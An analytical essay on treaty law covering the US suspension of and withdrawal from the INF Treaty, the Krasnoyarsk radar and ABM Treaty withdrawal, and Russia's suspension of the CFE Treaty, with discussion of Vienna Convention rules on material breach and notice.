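Within hours of the first press report in July 2014 that the United States had found Russia in violation of the treaty, Hollis (2014), in *Is Violating “Serious Obligations” of the INF Treaty the same as its “Material Breach”?*, observed that a treaty lawyer would have expected the word "breach" instead of "violation". "Breach" is the Vienna Convention's term, and Article 60 applies only if the breach is "material". Hollis inferred that the United States did not want to suspend or end the treaty under Article 60, because doing so would have released it from its own promises when its interest lay in keeping Russia bound for as long as possible.

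The word "violation" fitted better with the law of state responsibility, which requires a violating state to stop and lets the injured state take countermeasures. Hollis expected milder steps at first, known as retorsion, which are unfriendly but lawful acts such as cancelling aid. One reader of the post replied that the government might have wanted flexibility, or a phrase the public would understand. But the United States kept asking Russia to return to compliance for the next four years, which supports Hollis's reading. Congress was careful about the wording too. The House of Representatives put "material breach" into its draft of the defence bill for 2015, but Congress left the phrase out of the final act and declared there that keeping the treaty in force was in the national interest.

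The change of wording on 4 December 2018 therefore had legal consequences. Xiouri writes in *Some Remarks on the US Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* that until that day the United States could have chosen between countermeasures and suspension under the law of treaties. It chose suspension by declaring a material breach. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo described the suspension as "a remedy".

The United States had little difficulty fitting its accusation to the definition of material breach. Aljahani (2020), in *Legality of Suspension of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, complains that neither government said which provision the other had broken. Xiouri, however, cites a document in which the United States named Articles I, IV and VI, which contain the ban, and called them essential to the treaty's object and purpose. If Russia had tested and deployed a banned missile, it had plainly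 violated an essential provision. The governments disagreed about whether the missile's range put it under the ban.

### Three ways out

Nine days after President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, it was still unclear how it would do so. *Three Ways to Leave the INF Treaty* (Anderson, 2018) set out the options. Anderson, a former State Department lawyer, noted that Trump and the national security adviser, John Bolton, had spoken of both "terminating" the treaty and "withdrawing" from it. They had justified the decision by citing Russia's breaches, which matter most for termination or suspension under Article 60. They had also implied that they would like Russia to comply again, which makes sense only if the treaty still exists.

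Anderson first assumed that the treaty was bilateral, between the United States and Russia. On that assumption, withdrawal under Article XV and termination for breach would both have ended the whole treaty. If the two governments later wanted the limits back, they would have had to negotiate a new treaty, which would almost certainly have needed the support of two-thirds of the US Senate.

The United States could have suspended only the ban on making and testing missiles and left the rest of the treaty in force, including the duty to exchange notifications and the Special Verification Commission. Anderson also lists the inspection provisions among those that could have stayed in force, but these had lapsed in 2001. More importantly, suspension would have allowed the ban to return without a new treaty. Once both sides had stopped their breaches, or stopped invoking each other's, the full treaty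 would have bound them again.

Anderson expected the choice between withdrawal or termination and suspension to reveal what the administration wanted. Withdrawal or termination would suggest that it had no interest in returning to the treaty's limits, while suspension would suggest that it meant what it said about Russian compliance. The administration gave a mixed signal by both suspending and withdrawing, since Russia could still save the treaty by returning to compliance, but only until the withdrawal took effect on 2 August.

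At the State Department's *Briefing on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF)* (2018), two days after the finding of material breach, Ambassador Jon Huntsman said there was no reason to believe that Russia would comply. He described the new steps as carrying out the President's 20 October decision to leave the treaty. That decision came more than six weeks before the formal finding, so the finding cannot have prompted it, although the underlying accusation was years old.

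The terms for saving the treaty also became stricter. Under Secretary of State Andrea Thompson told the same briefing that Russia could get rid of the missile or the launcher, or change the system so it no longer exceeded the permitted range. By February, the United States would accept only the complete and verifiable destruction of the missiles, launchers and associated equipment (White House, 2019).

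### Bilateral or multilateral

The United States had made the INF Treaty with only the Soviet Union. In Xiouri's view, the treaty became multilateral when the Soviet Union broke up, with the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as its parties. Under Article 60, the United States could then suspend the treaty alone because it was a disarmament treaty. To terminate it, the United States would have needed the agreement of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, and Belarus was a close ally of Russia. Only Article XV allowed the United States to leave the treaty entirely without the agreement of other parties, and Xiouri concludes that this is "presumably" why it gave notice of withdrawal.

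The argument fails if the treaty was still bilateral, because Article 60 lets the injured party to a bilateral treaty terminate it without anyone else's consent. Anderson shows that it was at least possible to read the treaty as still bilateral. Under the Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of Treaties, which is separate from the 1969 Convention, a bilateral treaty with a state that breaks up becomes a set of parallel bilateral treaties, one with each successor that accepts it. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had joined that convention, and few lawyers think it states customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. But the United States had acted similarly after 1991 by discussing the old Soviet treaties with each successor separately.

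Anderson also mentions American statements that the United States had sought to "multilateralize" the INF Treaty through later agreements, but those agreements are not readily available. The United States had tried the same with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but the necessary agreement was never ratified, so that treaty most likely stayed bilateral until the United States left it in 2002.

American documents mostly support Xiouri's view that the treaty was multilateral. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department wanted "Russia and the other 11 successor states" to remain parties, as stated in its 2015 compliance report. That list is longer than Xiouri's, but it also describes a multilateral treaty. The United States mentioned "other Treaty Parties" in its diplomatic note of December 2018, and addressed its notice of withdrawal to them as well as to Russia.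 When the treaty ended, Russia named the same five parties as Xiouri.

However, the State Department's announcement that "the Treaty will terminate" if Russia did not comply within six months fits a bilateral treaty better, because a bilateral treaty ends when one side leaves. A multilateral treaty normally continues among the remaining parties, so on Xiouri's reading Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine should still have owed each other a ban on these missiles after August 2019. Xiouri acknowledges that it is unclear which rule ended the treaty for them, and suggests that they may have ended it by consent, since Russia declared it terminated for everyone and Belarus and Ukraine made similar statements. Xiouri does not mention a statement from Kazakhstan, whose consent would also have been necessary.

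The treaty was therefore probably multilateral, at least in the view of the United States. This makes Xiouri's account of the law persuasive, but Xiouri infers the motive and quotes no official who gave this reason.

The bilateral reading would also have made the suspension less useful, because Russia's breach gave the United States no ground for suspending its parallel treaties with other successor states. An American missile could then have violated the US treaty with Ukraine. A similar problem arises under a multilateral treaty if a state relies on the wrong part of Article 60. Aljahani thinks the United States might have suspended as a state "specially affected" by the breach, but that ground releases a state only from its obligations to the violator. The United States therefore needed the broader ground for disarmament treaties, which Aljahani also considers available. A notice of withdrawal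 addressed to every successor state avoided the problem because it worked on either reading.

| | If there were parallel bilateral treaties | If there was one multilateral treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspension for breach** | The United States could act alone, but only towards Russia | The United States could act alone, towards all parties |
| **Termination for breach** | The United States could end its treaty with Russia alone | It needed the agreement of all the other innocent parties |
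| **Withdrawal under Article XV** | It ended the treaty with each state that received notice | It released the United States; the others normally stayed bound to each other |

### Suspending only "its obligations"

In its statement of 2 February, the United States said that it had suspended "its obligations under the INF Treaty". Xiouri finds this confusing, because suspension under Article 72 releases both sides. If the American suspension was lawful, Russia no longer owed the United States compliance with the missile ban either, at least until the suspension ended.

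That is hard to reconcile with the American demand that Russia return to "full and verifiable compliance" within six months. The demand still made sense as a condition for keeping the treaty, and Russia remained responsible for its earlier breaches. But as Xiouri points out, if American officials believed that Russia stayed bound while the United States was free, they were not following the Convention's rules. Thompson told reporters that the treaty would remain in force during a suspension and that the United States would no longer have to carry it out, but he did not say whether Russia would still have to.

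The one-sided wording of the suspension would suit a countermeasure better, because a countermeasure leaves the violator bound by the treaty. But the United States had invoked a material breach, which a countermeasure does not require. A countermeasure would also have left the United States in breach of its obligations to Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

President Putin followed the announcement of 2 February with a decree on 4 March, and the Russian parliament passed a law in June. The decree was to last until the United States "rectifies its violations" or the treaty expired. A Russian official explained the law as a response to a gross American violation. *Russia Announces Suspension of Nuclear Arms Control Treaty with the U.S.* (Behles, 2019) reports Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov's claim that the United States had been in breach since it began testing armed drones in 1999. Xiouri therefore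 reads the Russian step as a second suspension under Article 60.

Whether Russia needed to suspend the treaty itself depends on whether the American suspension was lawful. If it was, the treaty was already suspended between the two countries, and the Russian suspension affected only Russia's relations with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Russia also could not treat the American suspension as a breach, so it would have had to prove one of its older charges to justify its own. If the American suspension was unlawful, the United States had stopped performing without a legal ground, and Russia had a new breach to complain of. Russia had a good reason not to rely on the release in Article 72, because it would have had to accept that the American suspension was valid and therefore that Russia had committed a material breach.

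Another explanation does not require an American breach. Hagiwara (2021), in *Suspension of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty prior to its withdrawal*, suggests that Russia was in effect using the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, an old contract law defence that lets a party refuse to perform an obligation as long as the other party is not performing its matching one. Russia would then have been avoiding a situation in which it observed the missile ban and the United States did not. *Reactions to Non-Performance of Treaties in International Law* (2012) argues that the defence still has a small role of its own where the other side's non-performance is lawful, as it would be here if the American suspension was valid.

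Hagiwara's reading fits the sequence of events, since Russia suspended the treaty only after the United States had. It fits Russia's stated reasons less well, because Russia accused the United States of violations. The defence's status in international law is also uncertain. *Non Adimpleti Contractus and a Problem of Overinclusiveness in International Law* argues that the defence exists, against what it describes as the leading opinion, and acknowledges that it overlaps with the other grounds for suspension. And if Article 72 had already released Russia, Russia had no remaining obligation to the United States that it could refuse to perform.

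### Sixty days instead of three months

On 4 December 2018, the United States set a 60-day deadline, which expired on 2 February 2019. The three months that Article 65 of the Vienna Convention normally requires would have ended on 4 March, which happened to be the day Putin signed the Russian decree.

The 60 days seem to have come from consultations with allies rather than from any reading of the Convention. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. INF Treaty Termination Strategy Falls Short* (2018) cites reports that the administration had planned to suspend the treaty and give notice of withdrawal on 4 December. The administration put this off for two months after Trump met Angela Merkel at a summit in Argentina a few days before that date. The White House later confirmed that Trump had granted the 60 days after consulting Merkel and other allies. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm,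 also credits European members of NATO with obtaining the delay. Without their intervention, the United States might have suspended the treaty without any notice.

Aljahani suggests that the shorter notice period may still have been lawful because of "special urgency". This reading is generous, since the United States had been publicly accusing Russia since 2014. In December 2018, Huntsman denied that the deadline was an ultimatum and said that two administrations had "very methodically worked" on the matter for five years. Russia's deployment of more missiles could support a claim of urgency, but Aljahani infers that claim from the short deadline and American references to "extraordinary events", and does not quote the United States making it. Russia would need the exception more, since it gave no notice period. Aljahani thinks Russia may have used the phrase "urgent measures" in its decree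 to invoke the exception.

Aljahani also doubted whether the United States had notified the other parties in writing, as the Convention requires. Xiouri describes a diplomatic note that the American embassy gave Russia on 4 December, stating the breach and the intended suspension. The note largely removes that doubt for Russia.

Waiting another month would not have been enough if Article 65 applied in full, because Russia rejected the accusation throughout. If its objection is dated to December 2018, the earliest either government could have asked for conciliation was December 2019, four months after the withdrawal took effect, so withdrawing under the treaty's own terms was faster than suspending it under the Convention's procedure.

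#### Whether Article 65 bound the United States

The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but never ratified it, so it is bound only by the Convention's rules that are also customary law. In its statement of 2 February 2019, it said that it was suspending the INF Treaty "in accordance with customary international law". Article 60 is widely accepted as custom, including by the United States. Lawyers disagree about whether the procedure in Article 65 is also custom.

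Hagiwara looked for the customary rule in state practice from before the International Law Commission drafted the Convention, and found little evidence. In the few cases where a government responded to a serious breach by mentioning a right to suspend, it did so in a diplomatic or political document and did not show how it would use that right. Those who wrote and adopted Article 65 regarded its safeguards as "progressive development", meaning a new rule that they wanted states to accept. Hagiwara concludes that the United States could apparently suspend on its own authority, outside the Convention's procedure. Anderson likewise writes that lawyers generally do not regard the three-month wait and the related procedures as customary law. Hollis adds that states largely ignore them.

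Aljahani argues, by contrast, that the United States must follow the Convention's rules on suspension, including those on procedure. Aljahani points out that the International Court of Justice has treated parts of the Convention as customary law, including in its 1997 Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros judgment, and has never denied that status to a provision. Aljahani also cites the treaty lawyer Anthony Aust, who thought that a minimum notice period might have become customary law.

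Most of this evidence does not adequately support the conclusion. The rulings that Aljahani describes mainly concern how to interpret a treaty and what grounds justify ending one, and a court's failure to reject a rule does not necessarily mean that it accepted the rule. Aljahani reads Pompeo's mention of customary law as an admission that the Convention's rules bound the United States, but Pompeo did not say which rules were part of customary law. Aust's suggestion is more useful, because customary law could require reasonable notice without setting the period at three months. The United States could probably meet that requirement, because it stated its accusation, announced what it would do and waited 60 days.

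Russia ratified the Convention in 1986, so it can rely less on this defence, at least towards other parties to the Convention. Neither suspension came before a court, and Aljahani concludes that neither can be classified as legal or illegal without evidence and a peaceful procedure for assessing it.

### What Congress preferred

The US Congress had pointed towards suspension well before December 2018, in its annual defence authorization laws. LegiScan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty Preservation Act of 2017* (2017) summarizes a 2017 Senate bill that would have gone further. If the President determined that Russia had tested, produced or possessed certain missiles, the bill would have required him to suspend the treaty and notify the "other state parties" of a material breach.

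The House wanted the defence act for the 2018 fiscal year to provide that the missile ban would no longer bind the United States under American law once the President had confirmed the Russian violation. The final act left that provision out. It instead expressed the sense of Congress, a formal but non-binding opinion, that the United States was entitled to suspend the treaty while Russia remained in material breach. It also authorized $58 million for military responses, according to the Arms Control Association.

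The act for the 2019 fiscal year, which became law in August 2018, borrowed the wording of Article 60. Section 1244 described Russia's conduct as a material breach that allowed the United States to suspend the treaty "in whole or in part" for as long as the breach continued. Section 1243 required the President to report by 15 January 2019 whether Russia was in material breach and whether the ban on producing and testing missiles still bound the United States under American law. The House had drafted the passage on breach as a statement of policy, but the final act made it a sense of Congress. The Congressional Research Service interprets this change as leaving the President, not Congress, to determine whether a material breach had occurred.

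Anderson read these acts as support for suspension and implied opposition to ending the treaty, because they called for measures to bring Russia back into compliance, which would have no purpose if the treaty no longer existed. Anderson thought this could matter in court because, under a framework from the Supreme Court's *Youngstown* case, a president's power is weakest when used against the will of Congress. The US Constitution does not say who may end a treaty, and recent presidents have done it alone. Courts had so far dismissed challenges to this practice without deciding who holds the power. Anderson considered the risk of a successful lawsuit real but remote, and recommended suspension alone, at least until Congress clearly supported going further.

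These texts suggest that Congress preferred suspension, but it is harder to read them as prohibiting withdrawal, which they did not mention. They also funded preparations for the end of the treaty. In November 2018, several Democratic senators tried to slow the exit with a bill that would have withheld money for new missiles until, among other conditions, the administration named an ally willing to host them.

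### What withdrawal added

Withdrawal protected the United States in case the 9M729 missile was found to be legal. Article 60 requires an actual material breach, and a state that suspends without one is itself violating the treaty. Aljahani thinks the United States should have proved its case through the treaty's inspections, but these no longer existed. Aljahani would also require proof for a withdrawal, while Anderson and Xiouri, like most writers on these clauses, leave the judgment to the withdrawing state. In a later article, *The Treaty on Open Skies in the Face of Withdrawals* (2021), Xiouri calls the conditions of Article 60 "much stricter" than those for withdrawal and doubts that suspension is an effective response to a breach. If a court had decided that the missile was legal, the American suspension would have been unlawful from February to August 2019, but the withdrawal could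 still have been valid.

Withdrawal was also permanent, whereas a suspension for breach lasts only as long as the breach. Russia could have ended a suspension by destroying the missiles, and the United States would then have had to stop building its own. An administration planning several years of missile development could hardly accept that. Bolton had favoured withdrawal before joining the administration. Withdrawal also constrained later presidents, who would need a new treaty and probably 67 votes in the Senate to restore the limits.

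China's missiles made the permanence of withdrawal more valuable to the United States. According to the White House fact sheet, China and Iran each had more than 1,000 missiles in the ranges covered by the treaty. Neither country was a party, so neither could breach the treaty, and the United States could not use Article 60 to respond to their missiles. It could use the withdrawal clause, because the growth of China's arsenal could, in Anderson's view, qualify as an extraordinary event. The United States named only Russia's conduct in its notice, but once the withdrawal took effect, it was free to deploy missiles against China regardless of what Russia did.

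Anderson was not convinced that the United States had to withdraw because of China. Bringing China into a three-way treaty would have required the same negotiation and Senate approval whether or not the old treaty survived. The United States could have built missiles to put pressure on China under a suspension while Russia remained in breach, and once Russia complied, the United States and Russia could have agreed to suspend the treaty together. This is a good argument if the aim was a new agreement, but not if a government wants to keep missiles in Asia indefinitely, with or without one.

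The suspension, by contrast, seems to have brought little military benefit. It freed the United States to test banned missiles from February 2019. In August, however, the Department of Defense said that its missile programmes were still in their early stages because the United States had complied with the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019) reported that flight tests would start that month, after the withdrawal had taken effect.

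## The ABM Treaty: a violation corrected and a later withdrawal

In the INF dispute, the United States both claimed a material breach and withdrew, but it had treated these responses separately under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. In 1988 it threatened to declare a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, a material breach. The Soviet Union later admitted the violation and dismantled the radar, and the treaty stayed in force. In December 2001 the United States gave notice of withdrawal without accusing Russia of any violation, and the treaty ended six months later.

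### Why the radar broke the treaty

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that neither country would launch a nuclear attack if it could not block the retaliation. It barred either country from defending its whole territory or preparing a base for such a defence. Each was allowed to protect two limited areas, and from 1974 only one.

Radars complicated these limits because a large radar that gives warning of an attack can also help direct interceptors. Article VI(b) of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972) therefore allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a party's territory and facing outward. A radar there can detect approaching missiles but is poorly placed to help defend the country behind it. Large radars also take years to build, so the other side would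 see a misplaced one long before it worked and know that a nationwide defence might be coming.

In July 1983 American intelligence analysts identified a partly built radar at Abalakovo, near Krasnoyarsk. They estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier. According to the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report since declassified, the site was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border. The antenna faced north-east, across eastern Siberia. The radar was therefore neither on the edge of Soviet territory nor facing outward, the two conditions the treaty set for new early-warning radars.

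The Soviet Union said that the radar was for tracking objects in space. If true, this was a good defence, because a side agreement to the treaty, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), exempted space-tracking radars from a limit on powerful new radars. But the design did not fit the explanation. The antennas tilted at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars. The radars that managed Moscow's missile defences tilted at 25 degrees, and an older Soviet satellite-tracking type used antennas at several angles to follow objects across the sky. The analysts concluded that the new radar was for early warning and would close a gap in Soviet coverage. This purpose was less alarming than missile defence, but it was the one that Article VI(b) restricted.

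In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, Colin Powell passed on to President Reagan a letter in which twenty senators argued that the radar was probably meant to direct missile defences. They cited its power, its closeness to Soviet missile bases and its inland position, which sacrificed six or more minutes of warning time. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a 1986 CIA report that instead concluded that the Soviet Union had chosen the site to save money and to be near transport.

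In a December 1986 note, Vitaly Katayev (1986), who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, conceded that the radar contradicted Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inward. In public, the Soviet Union continued to say that the radar was for space tracking. By mid-1988 the United States had raised the issue eight times in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two countries' delegates discussed compliance, without getting a satisfactory answer.

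### The argument over declaring a material breach

Reagan had declared the radar a violation in 1984, and he reported to Congress that the House of Representatives endorsed that finding by 416 votes to 0 in May 1987. But the United States had not called it a material breach. The treaty required a joint review every five years, and the next was due by October 1988. On 6 July that year, Reagan met his senior advisers to discuss whether to declare a material breach at the review. *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, records their debate.

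Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, had circulated a staff paper on what declaring a material breach would change. The United States had found a violation, so it could already respond in any way the treaty permitted, for example with new military programmes inside its limits. It would have to declare a material breach to go beyond those limits by suspending provisions. No agency had proposed suspending anything, and none had a specific response ready.

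The advisers agreed that the violation was serious and that the rule on radars was essential to the treaty. They disagreed over whether an unfinished radar could be a material breach. General Robert Herres, for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said there could be no material breach until the Soviet Union switched the radar on. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's Legal Adviser, reportedly took the same view. Attorney General Edwin Meese compared the Soviet Union to a burglar who climbs in through a window and back out, and has still committed a crime. Most agencies sided with Meese because construction had already used up some of the warning time the rule was supposed to provide.

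The majority's reading fits the rule's purpose, but Herres could have pointed to the text, which bans a party from *deploying* such radars and doesn't mention building them. The Vienna Convention's definition settles so little about the seriousness of a violation that even officials of one government who agreed on the facts could disagree about it.

Officials also considered the consequences of declaring a material breach, apart from whether the declaration would be accurate. Max Kampelman, a senior State Department official, called the term "magic words" that would signal an intention to withdraw, which almost nobody at the meeting wanted. Deputy Secretary of State John Whitehead added that the Soviet Union was better placed than the United States to build defences quickly if the treaty collapsed. Kampelman also read out Sofaer's advice that the United States might lose the political ability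 to act later if it declared a material breach and then did nothing.

Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, objected that the Soviet Union would use the Vienna Convention's dispute process to keep the United States "tied up for years", when the United States could respond proportionately without using the term "material breach". CIA director William Webster thought the radar was a material breach, but he predicted similar delays. Both assumed the process could slow the United States down, even though it had never ratified the Convention.

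Webster expected countercharges too. The United States had put a new radar into service at Thule in Greenland and was building another at Fylingdales in Britain. Soviet officials said both violated Article VI because they were outside American territory, while the United States said it was modernizing radars it already had there. The Soviet Union could also call a breach claim a pretext for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence programme. That charge would have been plausible, since Penney (2002), in *Is that Legal?*, recounts that the administration adopted a new interpretation of the treaty in 1985, supplied by Sofaer, that allowed it to test space-based defences.

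On the other side, Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci argued that if Reagan did not declare a breach in such a clear case, no later president would. William Burns, who was to lead the American delegation at the review, wanted to use the declaration as a threat. He asked for instructions to press for the radar's removal and, if that failed, to come home and let Reagan declare the breach.

Reagan mostly took Burns's approach but did not commit to declaring a material breach. In *National Security Decision Directive 312*, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, he instructed the delegation in August 1988 to say that without a satisfactory answer the United States would "have to consider" such a declaration. The Pentagon was to prepare a range of proportionate responses by 1 November. The White House announced on 8 August that the United States might declare a material breach (Reagan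 Library, 1988).

The review, held in Geneva from 24 to 31 August, failed. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the United States repeated the threat and said that halting construction was not enough. It also repeated a separate condition, that it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic arms, the long-range nuclear weapons then under negotiation, while the radar stood.

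Reagan never made the declaration. On 18 January 1989, two days before he left office, he noted in his diary that the United States viewed the radar as a "serious breach" and had no time to change that to a "Material Breach", according to an *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States.

### Why the Soviet Union gave up the radar

The first Soviet concessions came before the United States publicly threatened to declare a material breach. In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got permission to bring American members of Congress and journalists to the site, where they took more than 1,000 photographs. In October the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that construction would stop for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept only dismantling.

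A Soviet memorandum of 21 November 1987, published by the National Security Archive as *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, bears the names of six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. They preferred a trade in which both sides mothballed their disputed radars. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment at their Krasnoyarsk radar if both countries gave up their right to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years.

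The American threat of August 1988 did not noticeably improve these terms. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Shevardnadze, in talks with Shultz after the review, suggested turning the site into an international space centre. He also repeated the offer to dismantle the radar in return for a period in which neither side would withdraw. Another Soviet official, Viktor Karpov, asked Burns about dismantling only the transmitting antenna.

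A year later, at a meeting in Wyoming in September 1989, the Soviet Union dropped its conditions and agreed to eliminate the radar, according to FAS's *START-1*. It also stopped insisting that a strategic arms treaty depend on an agreement about missile defence. On 23 October, Shevardnadze told the Soviet legislature that the radar was "an open violation" of the ABM Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said that the leadership had taken some time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed the memorandum of November 1987.

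This sequence suggests that the Soviet wish for a strategic arms treaty did more to correct the violation than the breach language. By September 1989 the administration that had threatened to declare a breach was out of office, and no declaration had been made, but the United States was still refusing to conclude the strategic arms treaty that the Soviet Union wanted. When demolition began in May 1990, the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) described it as a bid to clear the way for that treaty. The two countries signed the treaty in July 1991.

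Domestic change explains the public admission better than it explains the demolition. The leadership could have removed the radar quietly, as an unneeded project. Instead, Shevardnadze admitted the violation in a speech that also called the invasion of Afghanistan an error, as the Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* noted, so the admission was part of a wider reassessment of past policy. But openness alone had not been enough to get the radar demolished, since Katayev had conceded the violation in private almost three years earlier and Soviet negotiators still went on asking for something in return.

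The threat of a material breach probably still had some effect, because the Soviet Union badly wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty. It had repeatedly asked the United States to promise not to withdraw, and a declared breach would have given the United States legal grounds to suspend the treaty's limits on SDI. The Soviet fear is easy to exaggerate, however. Podvig examined Soviet archives in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* and found that SDI was not decisive in advancing arms control talks and seriously complicated them.

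Giving up the radar was also a fairly small sacrifice, since American intelligence thought in 1988 that it was three to four years from working. In 2019, by contrast, the United States was asking Russia to comply with a treaty it had considered leaving in 2007 by destroying missiles it had already deployed. The Krasnoyarsk case is good evidence that a state can protest a violation for years, keep the treaty and get compliance. It is weaker evidence that calling the violation a "material breach" helps, since most of the pressure came from the American refusal to sign the next treaty.

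### The 2001 memorandum on suspending the treaty

By 2001 the United States found the ABM Treaty too restrictive. President George W. Bush wanted defences against missiles from terrorists and small hostile states, but Article V banned the development and testing of sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. The White House asked the Justice Department whether the President could suspend the articles that blocked these defences, with or without Russia's agreement.

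Yoo and Delahunty (2001) answered yes to both questions on 15 November in *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty*, a memo from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. They argued that conducting foreign relations is an executive function, so foreign-relations powers that the Constitution does not assign, such as ending or suspending a treaty, belong to the President.

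Yoo and Delahunty then relied on past practice. In 1979 President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without the Senate's consent, and Senator Barry Goldwater sued. A federal appeals court upheld Carter's power to do so, but the Supreme Court vacated that judgment and ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether he had that power. Yoo and Delahunty still found the appeals court's reasoning persuasive, and inferred that courts would not review a president's decision to end a treaty.

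Finally, they argued that a power to end a treaty must include the lesser power to suspend it, in whole or in part, since a suspended treaty still exists and can come back into force. They considered this power "wholly discretionary", so the President could use it whenever the national interest required, even if the suspension violated international law. The United States might then face sanctions, but the President would have acted within the Constitution.

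The argument that the power to withdraw from a treaty includes the lesser power to suspend parts of it does not carry over to international law. The ABM Treaty let each party withdraw on six months' notice, but it did not let a party immediately stop performing parts of the treaty. Russia could have agreed to a suspension, because the Vienna Convention lets parties suspend a treaty by consent. Without that agreement, the United States would have needed a ground such as material breach, which it was not alleging.

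A breach claim can also help a president justify ending a treaty under domestic law. Yoo and Delahunty acknowledged that scholars disagreed about the power to end treaties. They cited a brief in Goldwater's case by the jurists Myres McDougal and Michael Reisman, who argued that a president normally needs authorization from Congress unless the other side has committed a material breach.

No court reviewed the memorandum. In January 2009 Steven Bradbury, then the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, disowned its claim that a president has unlimited discretion to suspend treaties, and the Justice Department published the memorandum that March. When the United States suspended the INF Treaty ten years later, it alleged a material breach, so it did not need to claim unlimited discretion.

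### The withdrawal of December 2001

Bush chose the withdrawal clause. On 13 December 2001 the United States sent notices of withdrawal to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, although Yoo and Delahunty had thought a month earlier that the treaty was probably still bilateral. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the notices.

The "extraordinary events" in the notice all concerned states and groups outside the treaty. The United States wrote that since 1972 a number of them had acquired weapons of mass destruction or were seeking them, and that some were prepared to use them against Americans. Several states were also developing long-range missiles. The United States said it therefore had to develop, test and deploy defences. It described its relationship with Russia as cooperative and did not mention a violation.

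In 1989 the Soviet Union could end the dispute by agreeing to demolish a radar, because the United States was complaining that it had broken a rule. In 2001 the United States objected to the rule itself, so Russia could not save the treaty by changing its own conduct, and even a good compliance review would have had no alleged violation to examine.

The negotiators had foreseen withdrawals of this kind. In May 1972 the American delegation stated that if the two countries did not agree on fuller limits for offensive weapons within five years, American supreme interests could be jeopardized, and the United States would have a basis for withdrawal. Failing to reach that agreement would not have been a breach by either side. The five years passed without one, but the United States remained in the treaty.

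The grounds given in 2001 were still open to criticism because the clause requires events that "have jeopardized" a party's supreme interests, while the notice relied partly on missiles that other states were developing. Penney accepted that six months' notice technically met the treaty's requirements, but argued that national security might be a valid policy reason without making the withdrawal lawful.

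Russia did not pursue the legal argument. In his reply on the day of the notice, *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) acknowledged that the treaty allowed withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. He called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security, since Russia had missiles that could penetrate anti-missile defences. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

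## Russia's suspensions of the CFE Treaty and New START

Russia suspended the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in 2007 and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023. The United States, by contrast, considered suspending parts of the ABM Treaty in 2001 but chose to withdraw. Both the CFE Treaty and New START had a supreme-interests clause for withdrawal but no clause on suspension, so Russia needed a ground from general treaty law. Each time, Russia stopped inspections and data exchanges, and the other parties had to decide whether to keep observing the limits when they could no longer properly check Russia's compliance.

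### Russia's reasons for suspending the CFE Treaty

NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty to make a surprise attack in Europe harder. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, each alliance could keep up to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The parties exchanged detailed data on their forces every year, and inspectors could visit military sites at short notice to check the figures.

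The CFE Treaty was designed for two blocs, one of which, the Warsaw Pact, dissolved in 1991. In 1999 the parties signed an adapted version with national limits, and Russia made a separate political commitment to withdraw troops from Georgia and Moldova. NATO members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until the troops had left, so the 1990 limits stayed in force.

President Putin raised the idea of suspending the CFE Treaty in April 2007 and signed a decree in July. The suspension took effect on 12 December. Most of Russia's reasons concerned NATO's enlargement. Former Warsaw Pact members had joined NATO, which in Russia's view put the alliance over the treaty's limits. The Baltic states had joined NATO without joining the treaty, and the United States planned to station forces in Bulgaria and Romania. Russia also complained that NATO members had not ratified the adapted treaty.

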